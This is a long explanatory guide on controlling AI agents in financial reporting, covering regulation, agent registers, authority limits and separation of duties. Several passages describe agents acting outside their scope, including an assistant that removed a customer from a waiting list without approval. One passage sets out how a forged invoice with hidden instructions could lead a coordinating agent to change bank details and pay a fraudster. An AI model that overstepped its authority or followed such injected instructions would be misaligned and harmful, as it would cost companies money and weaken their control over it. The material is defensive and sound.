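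Hohl's main point is that management stays responsible for the accounts and for ICFR and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观点新媒体, summarises Hohl's other points. Management should govern these tools through its existing control framework. The company should have people review more of a system's work while the system's reliability is unproven. It may later stop checking every output in real time, but it cannot remove human oversight, and management still answers for the system's design, deployment, outputs and monitoring. Hohl described over-reliance on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

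A staff statement like this shows how the SEC's accounting office interprets existing legal duties, though it creates no new ones. On that reading, the invented company may let its agent pay most invoices without individual review if it has evidence that the agent had performed well enough to justify this and that someone still monitors the results. The finance leaders in Avalara's survey who would hold the vendor primarily accountable cannot do so for their own financial reporting.

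In August, the SEC also named the head of a new enforcement unit for financial reporting and accounting misconduct, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). The unit's remit is not specific to AI.

The PCAOB has moved more slowly. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said it had fallen behind and that audit firms needed clear guidance on validating and documenting AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Ho was speaking about the AI that auditors use, but an auditor without such guidance will also find it hard to judge a client's agent. In June 2026, the PCAOB created a process for audit firms to consult its staff on applying the standards, as Gibson Dunn also reported. A firm could presumably use it to ask how AS 2201 applies to an agent.

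### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Emett and colleagues' guide for COSO, published on 23 February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to apply the 2013 framework to generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code), including agents. Its purpose is to turn the framework's 17 principles into controls that managers can run and auditors can test, without creating a separate system of AI governance.

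Emett and colleagues start from five characteristics of generative AI. They want each output validated because outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong even when they sound certain. They also want risk assessment, change control and monitoring to be continuous or close to it, because models, prompts and data change often. The technology scales easily, so a small mistake can spread. If the invoice agent misreads one large supplier's discount terms, it may repeat the mistake on several hundred invoices before the month-end checks. Generative AI is also easy to adopt, so a company has to control who may build, deploy and use it.

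The last characteristic is that generative AI can help govern itself, for instance when several independent models check one another's answers. This could make it affordable to check all 11,040 unreviewed payments, whereas people could check only a sample. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the answers are right.

The guide then sets out a cycle of six steps:

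1. Set up a governance structure, usually a committee drawn from legal, compliance, IT, risk and operations.
2. List every current and planned use of generative AI, including unofficial ones, and give each an owner.
3. Assess the risks of each use against COSO's five components.
4. Design controls for the significant risks and decide how to measure whether they work.
5. Put the controls into daily operation, train the people who run them and tell everyone affected.
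6. Monitor the results, adapt the controls and return to the first step.

The order of the steps matters for a company that already has an agent running. If the invented company starts at step four by adding a payment limit, before it has listed its agents, it may not know that a second agent can edit the supplier records the limit depends on. Under the guide, a company should reassess significant changes before they affect operations, but there is no set length for a full cycle.

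The guide does not amend the 2013 framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) says that the guide is not a formally issued framework or a complete list of risks and controls, and that it sets no requirements. COSO adds that regulators may take a different view. A US company therefore cannot name the guide as the framework for its annual assessment. It still names the 2013 framework and may use the guide to apply it.

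Companies are not required to follow the guide. A company that ignores it must still satisfy the 2013 principles, including the one on significant change, and will need its own explanation of how its controls handle unpredictable outputs and vendor updates. The accounting firm EisnerAmper (2026) expects external auditors to refer to the guide increasingly when they evaluate controls over AI. If that happens, a company without an alternative may have to answer auditors' questions based on the guide. Copying every example in the guide would also be a mistake. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends treating the guide as building on the framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook".

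KPMG also warns that a company that corrects a design fault in its AI should ask whether the fault reveals a control deficiency. Suppose the invented company rewrites the agent's prompt after several duplicate payments. The new prompt may prevent more duplicates, but management still has to ask why its controls did not stop the earlier ones.

Companies can also voluntarily adopt the AI framework that Financial Executives International, one of COSO's five sponsors, released in June specifically for ICFR (FEI, 2026).

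### The UK's declaration on material controls

The UK Corporate Governance Code covers more of a company's controls than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Under Provision 29, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the board should review the company's risk management and internal controls at least once a year. It should declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not and what it is doing about them. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will make their first declarations as at 31 December 2026 and publish them in 2027.

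The code applies on a "comply or explain" basis. The listing rules require companies in the main commercial category to report against it, but a board may depart from a provision if it explains why. The code does not require an auditor to give an opinion on the declaration.

Each board decides which controls are material, and these can be financial, operational, reporting or compliance controls. In its guidance, the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, includes risks from new technologies such as AI among the matters to consider. An agent that schedules maintenance at a chemical plant might have little effect on the accounts and so fall outside ICFR. A UK board could still regard the controls over it as material, because a wrong decision could injure people or close the plant.

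### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a binding law written specifically for AI. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to recruit or monitor workers, judge a person's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. These duties would probably not apply to an agent that only pays suppliers. But whether a system is high-risk depends on how it is used, so the same agent would probably become high-risk if the invented company used it to rank job applicants, even if the software stayed the same.

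The act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score individuals, must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; for most companies, the higher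 figure applies.

The act sets no calendar for reviewing a deployer's controls. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. A company planning for compliance should take the date from the current consolidated text of the act, because many published summaries still give the original date.

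### Voluntary standards from ISO, NIST and Singapore

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. No general law requires organisations to follow it, but a customer may require certification in a contract. To be certified, an organisation has to assess its AI's risks and effects on people, justify which of the standard's listed controls it applies, and carry out internal audits and management reviews. It decides how often it does these, but must also reassess risks when significant changes occur. Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

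A certificate shows that an organisation has a working system for managing AI, but it cannot replace the ICFR assessment because it does not show that a particular agent pays the right suppliers. The organisation can use much of the underlying work, such as listing AI systems and recording changes, for both.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is also voluntary. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under it, organisations decide how often to review their risk management. The framework contains little about agents, but NIST began to address them more directly in February 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue is more technical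 than COSO's material and is most useful for identity and access.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, and of the three it applies most directly to agents that make payments. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data before use, name the people answerable for it, require human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions, and test and monitor the agent. It also recommends giving users the information and training they need. A bank transfer to a fraudster is very hard to reverse, so a company following this advice would think carefully before letting an agent pay a new account without human approval. The framework leaves the timing of reviews to organisations and does not replace their existing legal responsibilities.

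### Principles or specific requirements

Supporters of principle-based rules argue that detailed ones would soon be out of date. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of their tools but that "we will not dictate which models firms must use", according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*. The 1977 duty to follow management's authorisation supports this view. Congress wrote it for companies that paid by cheque, but the central question about an agent that makes payments is still whether management authorised them. The EU's experience also supports this view, because its law relies on a list of high-risk uses that leaves out an agent that moves $27.6 million a month, and the standards needed to apply the law were late.

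The argument for specific requirements is that principles work only if the people applying them know what to do, and EY's 2025 test of executives suggests that many do not. Under a general duty to identify significant changes, one company will treat a vendor's model update as significant, while another will never ask the vendor about it. Both may report effective controls, and investors cannot tell them apart. Telukunta and colleagues want new disciplines, which would go further than specific requirements.

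Official calls for more detail have been fairly modest. Ho asked the PCAOB for clear but principles-based guidance. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend standard disclosures on AI, including how boards oversee it, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. The recommendation is not binding and concerns what companies tell investors, not how they control payments. Atkins has warned that disclosure without a limiting principle can obscure more than it reveals.

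Specific rules seem most justified for records. Whatever technology it uses, a company can record which model version and instructions produced a payment and who approved the agent's limits. Under COSO's guide, companies should already keep similar records when they count an AI system's output as evidence that a financial control works. A binding rule requiring such records would probably need few updates and would make companies easier to compare. How many payments a person should check and how often an agent should be retested depend too much on the agent and the money at stake for one rule to fit every company.

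For now, a company revising its controls has to combine general duties that bind it with detailed advice that mostly does not.

| Law or standard | Who has to follow it | What the organisation must show | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SEC rules | US listed companies, with some exemptions for new ones | Payments follow management's authorisation; ICFR is effective; material changes are disclosed | Yearly assessment; quarterly for changes |
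| PCAOB AS 2201 | Auditors of larger US listed companies | Evidence that lets the auditor test key controls | Yearly audit |
| COSO's 2026 guide | Nobody; it helps apply the 2013 framework | Nothing by law | None fixed; repeating cycle |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | Companies in the UK's main listing category, on a comply-or-explain basis | A board declaration on material controls | At least yearly |
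| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Organisations using high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports | None fixed; ongoing monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it or accept it by contract | A working AI management system | Set by the organisation; yearly audits if certified |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Nothing by law | Set by the organisation |
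| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Nothing by law | None fixed; ongoing monitoring |

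## Listing the agents and deciding which ones need controls

A company can't revise its controls over an agent it doesn't know about, so COSO's guide calls for an inventory before any risk assessment. The inventory for agents is the agent register, a maintained list of the agents in use with each one's purpose, authority, owner, version and dependencies. Management can use the register to decide which agents need controls within ICFR and which of those to address first.

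### Agents that nobody listed

In *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit cybersecurity organisation, reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in their organisation during the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The title overstates the result, because an organisation that found and registered an agent during the year may have no unknown agents now.

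Token Security, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells software that discovers agents, so it benefits from a high figure. The figure also combines agents as different as a script that sorts a developer's email and one that posts entries in the ledger. But even if the true share were half as large, a company would be unwise to assume its own list was complete.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the same survey were highly confident that they could see their agents, while 82% had found agents they hadn't known about. At least half of all respondents must therefore be in both groups. The two answers can be compatible, because a company that searches properly will find agents and has some reason to feel confident afterwards. Some of the 18% that found none may not have looked.

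### Where to look

The company first has to decide what counts as an agent. In another Alliance survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and Strata Identity, which worked on that survey, acknowledged that the estimates reflected confusion about the term. Listing doubtful cases is safer, because omitting an agent could leave payments without controls, and an unnecessary row takes only a few minutes to fill in.

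Uniqus Consultech identifies four sources of agents: automation team projects, departmental experiments that became daily practice, features an administrator switched on in purchased software, and features a vendor added in an update. The automation team should have a project list and may already keep an inventory of bots. Departmental experiments show up in expense claims for AI subscriptions and in conversations with the people who do the work. For purchased software, someone has to look in the administrator settings to see which AI features are on, then read the vendor's release notes for any added since the last check.

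Purchasing records alone would miss many agents. In the Alliance's survey, unknown agents turned up most often in in-house automation and scripting (51%), followed by language-model platforms (47%), purchased cloud software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows written by developers (40%). Emett and colleagues recommend periodic scans or staff surveys to find unofficial uses.

The search also has to go beyond the finance department. For example, a warehouse agent that records deliveries might date a late-December delivery in January. The three-way match still works and the supplier still gets paid, but the company reports the debt in the wrong year.

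### Testing whether the register is complete

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries, recommends periodically comparing the register with the agents that are actually running and refusing access to any unregistered agent. Uniqus Consultech treats an agent in use but missing from the register as a control gap.

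A tester can check the register for missing agents by starting from the records that agents leave behind. For example, the accounting system can list every login used to start a payment or post an entry last month. The tester removes the employees' logins and looks for the rest in the register. If 14 remain and 11 are in the register, the other three might be ordinary bots, old connections between systems or unregistered agents, and someone has to find out which.

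The tester should then work in the other direction, picking rows from the list and confirming that each agent still runs in the version recorded. This can catch an agent that the company has recorded as retired but whose login still works. Only 21% of organisations in the Alliance's survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

Neither check will find every agent. Entries posted by an agent using a clerk's login look like the clerk's, although 300 entries posted between 2 and 3 a.m. would be a clue. An agent that only supplies information may never post anything. To find one, the tester can take a control such as the month-end accrual review and ask where each figure the reviewer sees came from. Blocking unregistered agents is stronger than searching for them, but it works only where access is under the company's control, and the company may not control access to a feature built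 into a vendor's software.

### Classifying agents by capability

Emett and colleagues classify generative AI into eight capability types, because a list organised by product or vendor is "a moving target".

| Capability type | What the AI does | Example in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Captures and interprets raw data | Reads the amount and invoice number from a PDF |
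| Data transformation and integration | Cleans, converts or combines data | Converts a supplier's units into those on the order |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Carries out high-volume tasks | Matches invoices with orders and starts payments |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Coordinates tasks with several steps | Collects month-end balances, reconciles them and assigns follow-up work |
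| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Produces forecasts, insights or draft analyses | Proposes an accrual for maintenance not yet billed |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scans activity for anomalies | Flags likely duplicate invoices |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condenses large amounts of information | Answers a question about the travel policy |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helps a person through a chat window | Helps a clerk write to a supplier |

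Classifying agents by capability lets the company reuse most of its risk assessment and many of its controls when it replaces its invoice agent with another vendor's. The new agent still reads documents and starts payments, so it can still misread a scan or pay twice. A register organised by product would need a new entry, and whoever wrote it might start from nothing. Classifying by capability also shows when a familiar product has changed, such as when a chat assistant gains the ability to post accounting entries, even if its name and price stay the same.

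The register still needs to include each agent's product and model version. When a vendor announces that it will withdraw a model, the company has to find every agent that uses it, and the capability types don't show which model an agent uses.

The types also overlap. Emett and colleagues classify matching invoices with purchase orders as transaction processing, while Uniqus Consultech puts it under transformation. A company can choose either, as long as it classifies similar agents the same way.

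### Deciding which agents are in scope

Not every agent needs controls within ICFR, and companies have had little help in deciding which do. Organisations are adding AI to their reporting work without established ways of scoping it under Sarbanes-Oxley, according to FEI Daily, a publication of Financial Executives International. Uniqus Consultech offers a usable test, though it is the consultancy's own and not a rule from COSO or the SEC. An agent is in scope if it does any of the following:

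- performs a control or supports one, for example by flagging duplicate invoices;
- supplies information that a control uses, such as the report a manager reads before approving payments;
- starts, approves or records a transaction;
- changes reference data, such as suppliers' bank details;
- can affect a significant account or disclosure in some other way.

A significant account is one that could reasonably contain a material error. The shorter list in *AI in Financial Reporting*, by the accounting firm BDO, fits this test. It covers AI used to map accounts, post to the ledger, make estimates, reconcile balances, apply accounting logic and classify data.

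The last item in Uniqus Consultech's test could cover almost any agent. For example, a chatbot that helps sales staff word contracts can affect revenue, because a changed clause may alter when the company can record a sale. To keep the test manageable, Uniqus Consultech advises starting with the significant accounts and the likely errors in them, then identifying the agents that affect them. If nobody can describe how an agent could plausibly lead to a material error, the company can reasonably leave it out of scope.

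If management leaves an agent out of ICFR, it should record the decision and the reason, so that an auditor can see the agent wasn't overlooked. An agent outside ICFR may still need other controls. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions could leak personal data without changing any figure in the accounts.

### When management relies on an agent

Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. The company then has to keep fuller evidence about the system. An agent can be in scope even if management doesn't rely on it.

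Emett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that matches journal entries, the individual postings to a company's accounts, with their supporting documents. Management is relying on the AI if it approves an entry after looking only at the system's output. It is not relying on the AI if the system only suggests matches and the control owner checks the entries against the documents again, for all items or a sample, and documents the review.

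The sample is a weak point in this distinction. Suppose a clerk rechecks 25 of the invented company's 11,040 unreviewed payments. If 1% of them were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 78% of the time. The company would be relying on the agent for nearly all its payments, whatever its documents called the arrangement. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* says reliance exists when management hasn't "sufficiently" repeated or independently validated the work. That is a better test, but it leaves management to decide how much is sufficient.

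Reliance also explains why a recommending agent can need controls even though a person approves everything it proposes. Suppose the person who approves the invoice agent's 960 recommendations sees only its summary, "price agrees with order, delivery confirmed", and not the order. If the agent misread the order, its summary will repeat the mistake, and the approver will have nothing to check it against. The approval then depends on the agent's output just as an automatic payment would. The agent meets the scoping test because it supplies the information that the approval control uses.

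*AI for ICFR*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, treats the AI as an assistive tool and human review as the primary control when a person approves each output. This approach is sound only if the reviewer sees more than the agent's account of its own work. Crowe accepts a reviewer's sign-off as one form of audit evidence, but a sign-off alone doesn't show what the reviewer looked at.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation report on AI in June 2026. The report listed the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that can weaken oversight. The FSB published the final version in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*.

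Reliance can also grow without anyone deciding it should. Staff check a new tool carefully, find it useful and gradually check less. *GenAI Reliance* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, calls this "reliance creep" and advises companies to look for review steps that have become shorter or disappeared since the tool arrived. The firm sorts uses of generative AI into three tiers. In the assistance tier, a person edits and signs off a draft. In the review tier, the output informs a financial, contractual or customer decision, and the company logs a structured human review. In the decisioning tier, the output directly influences a regulated, financial or material decision, and a person must sign it off.

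These tiers suit tools that people consult, but not the invoice agent, because even the highest tier assumes a human signature and 11,040 payments a month have none. A company that used the tiers without adding one for agents that take actions would have no suitable tier for its riskiest agent.

### What each row records and who owns it

Emett and colleagues suggest recording the capability type, owner, objective, data sources, model, means of deployment, importance, dependencies and changes for each use of AI. Uniqus Consultech adds the accounts affected, the agent's authority and whether a control relies on the agent. According to the FSB, some banks also record the tools each agent can use and the guardrails around it. Some large banks keep their inventories in dedicated software. Some banks with fewer uses of AI use a spreadsheet, which would be enough for the invented company. Its invoice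 agent might have the following row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Read supplier invoices, match them with orders and deliveries, choose the account to charge and pay |
| Volume | 12,000 invoices a month, averaging $2,500 |
| Authority | Pays 92% without human review (11,040 invoices, $27.6 million); recommends a treatment for 8% (960 invoices, $2.4 million) |
| Capability types | Data extraction; judgment; transaction processing |
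| Accounts affected | Cash, supplier debts, expenses and equipment |
| Data sources and tools | Invoices, orders, delivery records, approved supplier list; accounting system |
| Versions | Model, prompt and thresholds, each with the date of its last change |
| Dependencies | Vendor's hosted model; text-recognition software |
| Business and control owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Technology owner | IT manager |
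| Person who accepts the remaining risk | Chief financial officer |
| ICFR scope | In scope: starts, approves and records transactions |
| Reliance | Yes: the agent's own matching is the main evidence for unreviewed payments |
| Status | In live use |

The row should also link to the agent's exact permissions and to the events that will prompt a review.

Uniqus Consultech would split this into one row for each capability. That helps when the parts change separately, such as when a vendor updates the text-recognition software but not the model. But 200 agents with three capabilities each would need 600 rows, and staff may stop updating a list that long. The invented company could start with one row and split it when the parts have different owners or versions. Some banks that reuse one agent in several processes also keep a single record of its permitted uses and known risks.

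Naming people matters because responsibility for agents is often scattered. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented. In a small company one person may fill several roles, as the head of accounts payable does here, but the row should still show each role.

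Someone also has to own the whole register. A second-line risk team is a sensible choice, since the FSB suggests that the second line may keep the organisation-wide view of AI risks. Process owners in the first line would keep their own rows current. Internal audit can test the register but shouldn't maintain it, because it would then be auditing its own work.

### Which agents to deal with first

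A company with dozens of agents in scope can't design controls for all of them at once. It can prioritize them by five factors: what each agent has authority to do, whether anyone can reverse its actions, how many it takes, how fast it takes them, and how easily someone would notice a mistake. Uniqus Consultech also considers exposure to fraud and shared dependencies, since one faulty model can affect several agents.

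Reversibility can matter even when little money is at stake. In August, ASD (2026) highlighted a report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not undo the change.

The most dangerous of the five factors should set an agent's minimum priority, because adding up the scores can let several low ones hide one serious danger. For example, an agent that edits only 20 supplier records a month would score low on volume, but if it could change bank details, a single wrong edit could send every later payment for that supplier to a criminal.

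The invented company's invoice agent can be compared with an assistant that searches company policies and an agent that drafts accounting entries for an accountant to approve.

| | Invoice agent | Entry-drafting agent | Policy-search assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main capability | Transaction processing | Judgment | Knowledge retrieval |
| In scope for ICFR | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Reliance | Yes | Depends on what the accountant checks | No, if staff read the policy itself |
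| Authority | Pays most invoices alone | Proposes entries | Answers questions |
| Reversibility | Poor once the money has left | Good until the accounts are published | Good until someone acts on the answer |
| Volume | 11,040 unreviewed payments a month | Perhaps 200 entries a month | Varies |
| Speed | Can pay before anyone steps in | Limited by the accountant's approval | Immediate, but changes no records |
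| Ease of detecting errors | Mixed | Poor | Good if answers link to the policy |
| Priority | First | Second | Third |

The invoice agent comes first because it makes many payments on its own, and the company may not recover money paid by mistake. Even without controls, the company will learn of some errors because underpaid suppliers usually complain, but overpaid suppliers may not.

The entry-drafting agent deserves close attention despite its low volume. One accrual that is wrong by $5 million distorts the accounts as much as omitting 2,000 average invoices, and suppliers won't point out a missing accrual. If the accountant reads only the agent's explanation, its controls need to be nearly as strict as those for an agent that posts entries itself.

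The policy-search assistant can stay outside ICFR while staff use it only to find the right page. It comes into scope if an accountant asks it whether a $400,000 repair counts as an expense or an asset, and books the repair based on its answer without opening the policy. The company should either prohibit that use or treat the assistant as part of the control, and record the decision in the assistant's row of the agent list.

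## Setting what an agent may do and separating its duties

The agent register shows that the invented company's invoice agent now pays 11,040 invoices a month without human review, which may be more than management meant to allow. The company needs authority limits, which are technically enforced bounds on the actions, amounts or records open to an agent. It must also ensure that no single agent can both create a false debt and pay it.

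### From a written delegation to an enforced permission

Most companies have a delegation of authority, a document that sets out who may commit the company's money and how much. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives the example of a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. In practice, department heads might let anything under $2,000 through, and the accounting system might accept payments of up to $50,000 from the treasurer's login. A human treasurer knows the custom and keeps to it, but an agent that takes over the login can pay up to $50,000.

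Shariff argues that agents remove the human judgment that used to make up for mismatches between documented and actual authority, rather than creating those mismatches. Shariff proposes scoring the gap but has not yet tried the method in an organisation. Even without a score, a company can compare documented authority with last month's payments and the limits in the system before giving an agent any access, and management can decide which it wants to apply.

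The company then has to turn the delegation into conditions that software can test. No program can test whether an invoice is routine, so "approve routine supplier invoices" might become a requirement that the supplier is on the approved list, an order exists, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, the price is within 2% of the order and the amount is no more than $5,000. An invoice that fails any of these conditions goes to a person. Gong and colleagues call the resulting record a mandate. They also include in it the person who answers for it, the approval behind it and an expiry date, so that a permission lapses if nobody renews it.

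Next, the agent gets its own login, which no employee or other agent uses. The accounting system can then apply different limits to the agent and to a clerk, and the IT manager can switch the agent off without locking anyone out. Gong and colleagues want a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. A login shows only which credential was used, so the register still has to link the login to a purpose and a responsible person.

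The new login starts with no permissions and receives only those that the mandate requires, a principle known as least privilege. The invoice agent needs to submit payment proposals and to read, but not edit, invoices, orders, delivery records and the supplier list. The company also lists the tools, or software functions, that the agent can call. A tool that only submits a payment proposal is fairly safe, but one that runs any command on the accounting database would make the other restrictions pointless. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes an agent for customers' product reviews that can only publish a review or send it to a person. It has no tool for editing text, so it can't alter a customer's words, whatever its model produces.

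The last control is a gate, a separate fixed-rule program like the one Gong and colleagues tested. At the invented company, it would have the only credential that can release money. It might allow a $3,200 payment that meets every condition, hold a $7,400 payment for a person to review, and refuse a payment to a supplier that isn't on the approved list. It should take the bank account number from the supplier file, because an agent that has read a forged invoice may propose the forger's account.

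The gate will sometimes be unable to reach the records it needs. Gong and colleagues recommend that it refuse payments when this happens, and that the company have a manual procedure ready with named approvers. Without that procedure, staff under pressure to pay a supplier will probably find their own way to bypass the gate.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

A company could instead write "never pay more than $5,000" in the agent's prompt. This makes larger payments less likely, but the agent's login still allows them. The model may misapply the instruction or follow a conflicting one hidden in an invoice. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also raise the limit without touching the accounting system. To find the real limit, the company can ask how much the agent could still pay if the prompt were deleted.

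Checks in the software around the agent are better than a prompt, but the agent or an attacker may still get past them. In the simulation by Gong and colleagues, such checks blocked all 16 attacks that broke a rule on the amount, the type of asset, the mandate's expiry or a required approval. The 20 attacks that got through used an out-of-date policy, an injected instruction, a recipient or payment route swapped after the check, or an approval the agent had already used. Their own design therefore checks the separate program's permission again when the money moves.

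### Shared logins and standing permissions

Many organisations have not given their agents separate logins. In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents run under employees' identities, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. More than half (52%) used workload identities, which are logins issued to software. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some organisations used several methods. In the same survey, 68% couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, and 74% said agents often received more access than they needed.

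SecurityBrief US reports that Aembit, an identity and access management company, paid for the 228-response survey and helped write the questions. Aembit benefits from alarming answers, but the figures on login types are more trustworthy than those on opinions because IT staff can look up which accounts their agents use.

Shared accounts also make excess access hard to remove. Suppose the invoice agent shares an account with a nightly program that updates the supplier file. The IT manager can't remove the account's right to edit that file without breaking the nightly program, so the agent keeps that right too.

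Enterprise Management Associates and Cequence Security surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*). Only 33% gave agents least-privilege access, and the rest relied on broad standing permissions, which remain in force until someone removes them. Yet 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, so at least 61% of all respondents must have been confident without applying least privilege. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, as a payment gate does.

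In the same survey, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope; 29% reported measurable harm to the business, and 36% stopped the action before it did damage. Lagonsin's article does not compare organisations that applied least privilege with those that didn't, so it is unclear how many incidents least privilege would have prevented. Cequence also sells software that checks agents' authorisation as they act. Organisations had indefinitely paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and those agents' unused logins may still work.

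### Dividing the invoice agent's duties

The invoice agent currently does everything from reading the invoice to making the payment. Uniqus Consultech recommends dividing duties by what each piece of software can do. An agent that interprets documents should not post entries, and whatever posts entries should not be able to change reference data such as suppliers' bank details. The invented company could divide the duties as follows.

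| Duty | Who or what performs it | Access it needs | What it must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Invoice agent | Read incoming invoices | Change the original document |
| Matching it with the order and delivery | Fixed-rule program | Read orders, deliveries and the agent's extracted figures | Edit those records or the 2% tolerance |
| Coding it to an account | Invoice agent proposes; accounting system posts after a successful match | Read the list of accounts and submit an entry | For the agent: post its own entry |
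| Releasing the payment | Payment gate within the limits; a person above them | Payment credential | Change the supplier's details or the limits |
| Changing bank details | Employee outside purchasing and accounts payable, after phoning the supplier | Edit the supplier file | Release payments |
| Changing prompts, tolerances and limits | IT manager makes the change; chief financial officer approves it | Edit the settings | For the IT manager: approve the change |

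The agent can keep reading and coding invoices because neither task moves money. A wrong code can still distort the accounts, so coding needs its own checks. A fixed-rule program takes over matching because the agent would otherwise be confirming its own reading of the invoice. The program compares the agent's figures with orders and deliveries that other people recorded, and will catch most misread amounts. It is less useful for services, which usually have no warehouse record. For the invoice that says "site attendance, March", the agent can suggest the right line of the maintenance contract, but someone at the site has to confirm that the contractor came.

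Uniqus Consultech adds two safeguards for bank details. Any change should go through a holding period before the next payment run, and any attempt by an agent to make one should trigger an alert. The alert is useful even if the attempt fails, because an invoice agent has no reason to edit bank details, so a single attempt suggests either a serious fault or an injected instruction.

The table's last row covers an easily overlooked conflict. Emett and colleagues advise separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. An employee with both powers could raise the payment limit, approve a false invoice and then restore the original limit.

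### How a coordinating agent gathers the powers

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily divide the duties. Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with four smaller ones. One reads invoices, one maintains the supplier file, one posts entries and one submits payments. A fifth agent coordinates them, but it has no access to the accounting system and can only send them tasks.

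An auditor who reviews the five logins will see one duty assigned to each of the four agents and none to the coordinator. Then a criminal sends an invoice with hidden instructions. The coordinator follows them and tells the supplier agent to enter a new bank account, the posting agent to record the debt and the payment agent to pay it. Each agent performs its usual kind of task, but the coordinator has in effect started, approved, recorded and paid the transaction. Uniqus Consultech warns that an orchestrating agent can hold all these duties unless the system's design prevents it.

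The design fails because the other agents treat a request from the coordinator as permission. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* that any authority one agent passes to another be narrow and short-lived, and that the system recheck it when the action takes place. Song also recommends a check at every handoff, and advises writing the rules for the whole system before those for each agent, because outputs that look sensible separately can combine into an invalid result.

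An access review therefore has to cover what each agent can get other agents to do, as well as what its own login allows. The auditor starts with the coordinator, identifies every task it can send to other agents, and checks which tools those agents can use. If those tools give access to both bank details and payments, the company has lost its segregation of duties. The review should also cover shared data, since the supplier agent might write "account verified" in a note that the payment agent relies on. Telukunta and colleagues propose that teams declare such connections in the register, and that the company block any agent with an undeclared connection from going live.

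The company doesn't have to break every link. If only an employee who takes no instructions from the agents can change bank details, a deceived coordinator can still pay too much or too early, but only to a supplier the company knows.

### How much the agent may pay

A cap on each payment limits the damage from one error but not from a run of them. Suppose the gate lets the agent pay up to $5,000 at a time. If a fault or an attack produces 600 payments in a day, all at the cap, the company could lose:

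600 × $5,000 = $3 million

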